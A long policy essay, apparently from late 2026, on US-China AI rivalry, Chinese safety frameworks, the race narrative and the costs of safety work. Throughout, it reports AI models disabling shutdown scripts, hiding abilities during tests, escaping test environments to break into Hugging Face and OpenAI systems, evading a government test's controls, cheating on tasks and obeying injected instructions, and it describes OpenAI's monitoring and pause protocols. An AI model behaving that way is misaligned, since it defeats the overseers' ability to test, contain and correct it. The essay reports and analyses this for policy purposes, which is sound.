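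Even so, the warning was awkward for China, because open-weight models are one of its clearest successes. Phoenix cites research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which found that China accounted for 17.1% of worldwide open-model downloads over the past year and the United States for 15.8%. If the committee had only wanted to embarrass the Americans, it would have had little reason to dwell on open-weight models.

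The committee warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping information about them out of training data. Biden and Trump both asked American agencies to test for much the same risks. In a commentary quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the revision a "major leap". Wang interpreted it as expanding the goal from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control.

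National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, says in its preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency as models improve themselves, and that its speed and direction might move beyond human prediction and control. The 2024 framework had treated this as a future danger, but the new one cites industry reports that some models have already disabled scripts meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities when they noticed a test, or broken out of test environments into real systems. It also calls for work on common principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

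In the same framework, the committee called innovation the "first priority" of AI governance and the prevention of risk the "starting point" and the end goal. Officials could cite that wording to defend almost any choice between the two. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and actions, but they thought the technical detail of Framework 2.0 might be a sign that safety was gaining real weight. Framework 3.0 supports both parts of their assessment.

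### Proposals to the rest of the world

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main diplomatic text on AI safety, at a Beijing summit on 18 October 2023. In it, China asked all countries to keep AI under human control and to test systems according to the risk they pose. China also used it to complain about American policy, opposing the use of technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before.

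China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after Trump's action plan. China proposed testing AI for risks, sharing information about threats and responding jointly to emergencies. It also called for more computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang also suggested a new international body.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create that body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders and reports that WAICO is outside the United Nations system. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that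 the members want to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Guterres, who attended, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The United States is not a member of WAICO, so the organisation cannot settle how the two leading AI developers treat each other. It may strengthen China's position more than it improves safety. Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South's call, and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Countries that train their specialists in China and write rules with Chinese officials are more likely to adopt Chinese systems, and Washington wants the same kind of influence from its AI export programme.

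At the conference where he announced the new body, Xi also said that China must prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* takes this as a sign that he had put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. Chinese officials can now cite him when they ask for money or rules to prevent loss of control. But his words don't show how much he would let Chinese AI development slow to keep AI under control.

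### The planning agency and *Qiushi* in November 2026

At the planning agency's 3 November press conference on new sources of economic growth, Wang Ruomeng also answered a question about safety. The fullest account is Zhou Yifei's *How to Deal with the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (2026). Wang promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" AI law, and safety standards covering AI systems from development through to use. The government would push developers to disclose risks promptly and to report accidents and vulnerabilities. It would also give companies transition periods, help them cut compliance costs and open sandboxes with more room for trial and error.

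Phoenix is premature in describing these plans as part of one of the world's most comprehensive systems of AI safety governance. China still had no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) pointed out the next day, and Wang gave no date for one. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. A duty to report accidents would be a real step, since developers would have to reveal failures they might prefer to hide, but in November it was only an intention.

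Wang also said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone. As evidence, Wang said that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international security incident, according to Sina Finance's *AI Safety Challenges Require Countries to Act Together* (2026). The incident was probably the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test. Hugging Face investigated it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

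The strongest Chinese statement about loss of control appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. (The Chinese for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.) The *Qiushi* website's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026) repeated the passage on 27 November, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

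*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, co-author of the Carnegie analysis, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for a slowdown. Sheehan was assessing what a Party journal was willing to print, which does not show that the leadership has changed its policy. Qing Yuan lists no office that would suggest it has.

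Qing Yuan's essay devotes one sentence to human survival, after longer passages on forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It recommends safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. It advises countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. This is reasonable advice in a trust dilemma, but it is a slow way to deal with models that are already escaping constraints.

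Other senior officials worry more about other dangers. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that ranked threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyber threats second. It did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. In *Qiushi* that April, Chen had named the technology contest between great powers as one of six threats to China. An article signed by the security minister is at least as good a guide to government priorities as one by a writer without a stated office. The threats he names give China reasons to control AI at home and to compete abroad.

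### Whether restraint is cheap for the country behind

A sceptic would expect a country in second place to talk this much about danger, because it gains when the leader slows down. Suppose China is six months behind. If only American companies delay every new model by three months for safety tests, the gap shrinks to three months. If both countries' companies delay, it stays at six. If only Chinese companies delay, it grows to nine. So China loses nothing by urging the Americans to be cautious, and might gain. It would fall further behind only if it limited its own companies and the United States did not do the same.

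Much Chinese writing fits this suspicion. After the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong Yan's commentary on the *Qiushi* website, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?* (2026), blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong asked the world's leading AI companies, most of which are American, to develop AI prudently, but said that giving up development was not the answer. Committee 260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Under that definition, relaxing the controls would count as improving AI safety, even though it could also help China catch up with the United States.

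The sceptical reading is hard to reconcile with what happened in September 2026, however. Anthropic was calling for slower AI development, and a China that wanted above all to slow the Americans could have applauded. Instead the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A sceptic can fairly answer that American executives wanted a coordinated slowdown, which would have kept China in second place. But the sceptic is then arguing that Beijing wants to protect its position and will reject caution that does not help it, rather than that Beijing calls for caution because doing so requires nothing of it.

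The timing of China's warnings is also some evidence, though weak, that they are sincere. A country that praises caution only because it is behind should lose interest as it catches up. Zhou Li writes in *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing, and notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking after its release in July. Over the same two years, Committee 260's warnings about loss of control became more specific and more urgent. But the frameworks may have changed simply because models had begun to misbehave in ways that nobody could ignore. Those models included Kimi K3, which got past the controls of a British government test in August.

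The frameworks' intended audience is better evidence of the government's intentions. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, rather than to impress foreigners. The committee released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Four months after the first framework, the committee had also drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. The government would not have needed to do any of this if it only wanted to lecture the Americans. The frameworks therefore look like real preparation, though preparing to control a danger requires much less sacrifice than slowing down for it.

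### The rules that bind Chinese developers

Defenders of China's record reply that Beijing has already limited its own companies. The best example is the interim measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), which took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a developer needs the regulator's acceptance before launching a chatbot for the Chinese public. US federal law places no comparable requirement on American developers.

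Chinese companies needed more room to compete, and the CAC weakened these measures before they took effect. Its draft of April 2023 covered research and development as well as public services, and required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version exempted anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy. The CAC kept the ban on content that threatens state power or breaks with "core socialist values".

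The exemption matters for loss of control because a Chinese laboratory could train a model that deceives its supervisors, and use it internally to design the next one, without coming under the 2023 measures. Biden's reporting rule, which Trump revoked, was aimed at this stage of development.

Two later sets of rules place more demands on companies. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, which helps people recognise forgeries. A national standard on the safety of generative AI services took effect that November. It is formally only a recommendation, but regulators can use it when they assess a service. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so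 fiercely and update their models so fast.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closest to regulating loss of control. The CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk and wanted users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Companies that follow these instructions must spend money on safeguards and may have to sell less independent agents. But the guidelines cover agents already in use, and do not limit how capable a laboratory may make its next model.

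So the reply to the sceptic is right about the 2023 measures and the labelling rules, and partly right about the standard and the agent guidelines. It does not apply to the three safety frameworks, the diplomatic proposals or the *Qiushi* essay, which contain most of the language about human survival and escaping control. According to Sheehan and Singer, the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been control of politically sensitive content. Chinese developers therefore bear real costs, but mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Still, the CAC can already keep a chatbot from the public until it passes an assessment. It would need new questions and people able to judge the answers to test for deception or dangerous biological knowledge as well, but it would not need a new kind of law to do this for public services.

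## Whether the two countries are racing for the same prize

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that each government wants the lead in AI more than it fears a disaster. The value of that lead depends on the winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first state to reach advanced AI would be than the second.

Suppose the first state to finish the race gets 100 points, and careful testing lowers a state's chance of finishing first by 20 percentage points. If the winner takes all and the second state gets nothing, testing lowers a state's expected score by 20 points. If the second state finishes a few months later and still gets 90 points, testing lowers the expected score by only 2. A government that valued the added safety at 5 points would skip the tests in the first contest and run them in the second, even though it cared equally about safety in both.

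AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* similarly distinguishes military victory from economic victory, and compares economic victory to securing oil. A country with less oil than its rival is poorer, but it isn't at the rival's mercy.

### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is one of the best-known arguments that the contest is winner-takes-all. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to beat China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He also feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

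The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Trump has since said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

People who think China wants the same prize can point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies. In September 2025 he set out a roadmap to superintelligence in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them.

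Wu's last stage is also how a small lead could become decisive. AI systems that can write code and run experiments help build better systems, which are better at building the next ones. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could also improve the design of chips and the factories that make them, and that each success attracts more investment. If these feedback loops are strong enough, they produce an "intelligence explosion".

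Experts usually estimate that China is six months behind the United States, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Suppose they are right and China follows the same path. If the best systems become twice as capable every year, the American ones are always about 1.4 times as capable as the Chinese ones. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the American systems 64 times as capable. The doubling times are invented, and capability has no agreed unit, but the example shows how the gap in capability can widen while China stays six months behind.

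China would still reach the same level six months later. The lead would be decisive only if the United States used those months to do something China could not undo, such as disabling China's nuclear weapons.

Many AI researchers take the first half of this argument seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would start advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey does not settle the second half. Sceptics point out that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production, and a state that needs three years to build a new weapon will have used up a six-month lead long before the weapon is ready.

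### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can strike back after an attack. To prevent retaliation, a superintelligence would have to find and destroy the other side's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that let nothing through. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures. An attack would also have to succeed almost perfectly, since a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

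Rendall and colleagues are less confident, comparing people who speculate about what superintelligence could do to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to be unsure about Fearon's conclusion, but not to expect the opposite. They also report a more ordinary doubt, that the trailing country could steal the leader's methods and make the advantage short-lived.

If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race could still lose markets and influence but would not face conquest. That would make the race more like competition for oil. But governments might not act on this, because a leader who merely suspects that a rival is about to neutralise their own country's missiles may be quick to fire them in a crisis.

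### Three dangers in trying to win

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing for the prize would be dangerous even if it exists. The United States might lose, and a government that starts an all-out race because it considers second place intolerable makes its rival more likely to try hard to win.

A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country falling behind might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. If one side seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack its data centres first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

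Rendall and colleagues do not think a preventive attack is likely at present, because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. But that disbelief could fade quickly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. This danger poses a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which requires the Chinese government to understand that the United States is about to gain lasting power over it and still not attack American data centres.

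The last danger is loss of control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escapes control might dominate the world, and then neither state would have won. The mechanism that could make a lead decisive also makes this danger worse. In the example above, capability doubles every month, so by the end of a two-month safety test, the newest systems would be four times as capable as the one tested.

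A larger advantage for the winner does not always justify taking more risk. It makes arriving first more valuable, but if it comes from AI that rapidly improves itself, the winner is also more likely to lose control of what it has built. The slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" leaves out that risk, which a government would have to count against the value of winning.

### The races China is running

A different objection is that China is competing for other things, as the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He divided the competition into several parts, including the best models, computing power, worldwide standards, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one part does not guarantee a lead in another, so he thought each country would most likely lead in some. The widest gap was in computing power, the specialised chips and data centres that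 train and run AI. American companies controlled about 70% of the world's supply and Chinese companies about 10%.

In testimony to Congress that April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology that would help many parts of the economy, not AGI. He contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone.

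Chan described three races that mattered more to China. The first is efficiency. Chinese laboratories have reduced the computing power their models need by activating only some of the parameters for each piece of text and storing the parameters less precisely. The second is adoption. Chinese laboratories release open-weight models that developers can use cheaply, and Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The third is putting AI into physical products. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

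Both countries can win these races. A Chinese factory that uses AI well does not stop an American one from doing the same, and an American company that delays a model to test it does not give China lasting supremacy. China's adoption targets still create some pressure to compromise on safety, but this would probably lead to accidents and misuse rather than a superintelligence nobody can control.

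China's priorities do not prove that it doesn't want the larger prize. Chan himself attributes those priorities partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A lab that cannot buy enough chips has to work on efficiency whatever its ambitions, and it might spend like an American company if it could. VandeHei also thinks both governments expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and to win economically and militarily. If so, they disagree more about how to pursue AI than about what leading in it would bring.

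On the Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said that people on both sides use the idea of a race to advance their own aims. He thought Americans often used it to justify policies after the fact, while in China it was more "baked into" politics and the economy. His view is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is an American invention.

### Who promoted the race story

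Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes only that China has been trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. China does compete for leadership in AI. In October 2018 Xi ordered the country to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records.

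*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper he published with three colleagues in April 2026, traces how technology companies spread the story. Co-author Yi-Ling Liu drew on it for an article in Transformer. The article dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology and defence companies soon began citing China in requests to the government.

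| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | It had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Its companies would pull ahead if the US restricted facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | It was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
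| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead" | Defeat of the bill |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | It could surpass the United States if it built powerful AI first | Tighter chip controls |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser chip controls |

Some of them gained a great deal. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

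Altman's claim about China is the clearest case of someone using a doubtful story to ask for money. An American official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The other entries are harder to judge. Amodei and Nvidia both invoked competition with China but wanted opposite policies on chips, so the story cannot have helped the whole industry equally. Someone who profits from a warning may also believe it, and the warning may be true. Transformer's article acknowledges that some people spreading the story are sincere.

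There is less evidence on how far the lobbying changed policy. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation talk differently once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Shakeel Hashim, another co-author of the paper, told the same publication that lobbyists keep mentioning China "because it works". Neither is neutral. Many politicians also had their own reasons to worry about China, and at a Senate hearing in May 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

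Policy advisers mattered as well as companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials' concern about misuse of advanced AI in general narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to a fear of what China might do if it reached AGI first. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips. Transformer traces that policy to a small circle of officials with links to a few research institutes. It also names Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded some of those institutes, as an influence, and discloses that the foundation is its own main funder.

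This evidence gives good reason to discount what American companies say about China's intentions, but it cannot show what those intentions are. The statements and actions of Chinese laboratories and planners are much better evidence of that, and some of them changed during 2026.

### The newest evidence from China

In January 2026, the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai) and Tsinghua University held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap with American companies on AI that improves itself. By November, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it created new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving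 AI advances towards AGI*). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

On the podcast in June, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it took AI seriously but AGI was not its overriding goal. In November, jacquesthibs described Chinese AI companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI means superintelligence. Chan was describing the whole country and jacquesthibs only its companies, so the two descriptions do not show that attitudes changed between June and November. But it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese laboratories have little interest in AGI.

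The government's position is less clear. China's new five-year plan, published in March, mentions exploring development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Transformer took the cautious wording to mean that Beijing had not committed to a particular approach. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the term probably does mean AGI this time, because the plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models. Both may be right, because a government can name AGI as a goal and still do little to reach it quickly.

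A state-led race would probably need the government to concentrate scarce chips in a few hands, and Transformer found no concerted attempt to do this. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They still held this view in October 2026, after months of open talk about self-improvement in Chinese companies.

Adoption and AGI may not be separate races, however. Some Chinese researchers think that AI must learn from the physical world to become general. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers who expect AGI to emerge from systems that learn from the whole range of human activity and improve with everyday use. For them, putting AI into factories and hospitals is a way of building AGI. The AI Plus programme could therefore help China build AGI, even though its text never mentions that goal.

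Comparisons between the countries can also mislead when they set American companies beside Chinese officials. The American companies talk most about superintelligence, but until recently the Trump administration sounded much more like Beijing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks said winning meant having the world run on American technology. The two countries look more alike when companies are compared with companies and officials with officials. Companies in both want AGI, and both governments want their technology to spread at home and abroad. The largest difference is in money and chips.

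Chinese scientists seem to expect slower change than many Americans do. According to ChinaTalk, they do not generally foresee a rapid explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone. If they are right, a six-month lead would stay small, and a country would lose little by taking time to test carefully. Some Chinese scholars doubt even the economic benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Jiang Yuhao's argument that AI has raised productivity mainly in the technology sector.

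Scientists who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion have less reason to race, but may also take loss of control less seriously. VandeHei wrote in September that China was not much worried about AI ending humanity. That is too sweeping, because the November *Qiushi* essay on an "intelligence explosion" shows that at least some people close to the Party now take the American idea seriously. They could respond by being more careful or by hurrying.

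### How a false belief could start a race

In the trust dilemma described earlier, each state does best to keep its safety measures if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose China is 70% likely to keep them, but Washington believes the race story and puts the likelihood at 30%. Washington cuts its own safety measures, and China sees this and does the same. American officials then have real evidence that China is racing, although their own mistake led China to race.

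Something like this has already happened with chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips before 2023, by Chan's account, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41%. He says that American controls pushed China's existing efforts "into high gear", and compares the resulting semiconductor programme to the Manhattan Project. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, but they made that goal urgent, and to Americans the result looks like racing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange of controls and countermeasures a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

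The story can also weaken the position of people who want restraint. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, Transformer reports. An official in Beijing who proposes slowing down has to explain why China should slow down while the United States says it is trying to win.

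Chinese leaders could therefore join a race to superintelligence even if they doubt that it is near. They would only have to think that Washington believed in superintelligence and had some chance of building it.

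## Whether safety costs capability

Fear of a rival gives a state a reason to cut safety only if safety slows its developers down. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that it does. The length of the delay also matters. A country six months ahead would keep most of its lead after a two-week delay, but a six-month delay would erase it.

### The parts of the safety tax

The safety tax has at least four parts. Testing delays a model's release or the next stage of its training. Monitoring and safety research use chips and researchers that could otherwise improve the next model. Safeguards keep customers from using some of a model's abilities. Secrecy and containment (keeping a model inside closed computer systems) slow developers' daily work.

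Only some of these losses weaken a country in a race. A company that finishes a model but sells it to only a few customers loses revenue, but its country still has the model. If one company stops training for a month, that sets its country back a month only if no other domestic company is equally advanced. A rule that stopped every American developer for a month would therefore reduce the American lead more than a month's pause at OpenAI alone would.

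Some safety work also makes a product better. The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the use of AI agents. A company that stops its agent from deleting the wrong files makes the agent safer and easier to sell. The Consensus also says that countries can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

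Using safety research may set a developer back more than sharing it would. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. Companies would not need these incentives if safety were always profitable. It is least likely to be profitable when customers cannot see the danger, as when a model hides its abilities from testers inside a laboratory. This is a loss-of-control problem, the area where American and Chinese interests overlap most.

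### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. The first pause followed its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra, its strongest model at the time. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

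OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. The share of the company's total computing must be smaller, since some work isn't monitored. But OpenAI had few chips to spare. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

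Monitoring can also interrupt training. The monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they have to pause the run (Fortune, 2026). A sensitive monitor would therefore take up training time as well as chips.

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI then resumed with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training. This isolation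 is somewhat inconvenient for researchers because a model in training cannot look things up online, but it probably also makes the model harder for a foreign spy to steal.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI and every other American AI company had stopped all work for that long, the United States would have lost about a seventh of a six-month lead over China. OpenAI said the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but published no estimate of the capability it lost. It had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the first pause. It might have launched Astra earlier without the pause, but the delay did not take it out of the competition.

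OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, and any company would want to repair that damage. The August pause shows that a leading developer can give up some speed without an agreement, but part of the benefit was ordinary protection for OpenAI itself.

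### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was in sales. On 7 April 2026 it revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview so they could secure their software. Nine weeks later it began selling a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November it kept access divided for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

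A laboratory's own staff can still use a model that is restricted for customers, so the restriction need not slow work on the next one. Lost revenue can eventually slow that work, since revenue pays for chips. But in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race after two profitable quarters. Holding back Mythos had evidently not ruined its position.

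Safeguards can also hinder people outside the company that imposes them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face was working on the defence, but safeguards on American models led it to use a Chinese competitor's model. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

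Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August pause. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to stop work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". The restricted release of Mythos supports the claim about revenue better than the claim about the lead. Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave Amodei a reason to present the company as both careful and successful.

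### Whether the safer model is the weaker one

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. It found that developers who skimped on safety did not have stronger models, which is evidence against the idea that safety always reduces capability.

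The center tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American frontier models. The center also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The best American model also solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

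DeepSeek's models were therefore behind on both safety and capability. This does not show that DeepSeek could have added better safeguards without losing capability, since it also had fewer chips and less money than its American rivals. All three of its models were open-weight, while three of the four American ones were closed. A company can add filters around a closed model, but it cannot force people who download an open one to use them. The center is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad. The differences are too large to dismiss for that reason, but the models tested were from 2025.

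Chinese researchers also test for dangerous abilities. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 models in seven risk areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion between models, and AI research without human control. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, and all stayed in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

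Within a year the hacking result was out of date, at least for American models. But the laboratory's general approach is still relevant to the second premise. The laboratory promotes an "AI-45° law", under which safety and capability should rise at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph. A developer that followed this rule would have to slow down whenever its safety work fell behind.

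Newer American models differ so much that a national average would hide most of what matters. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
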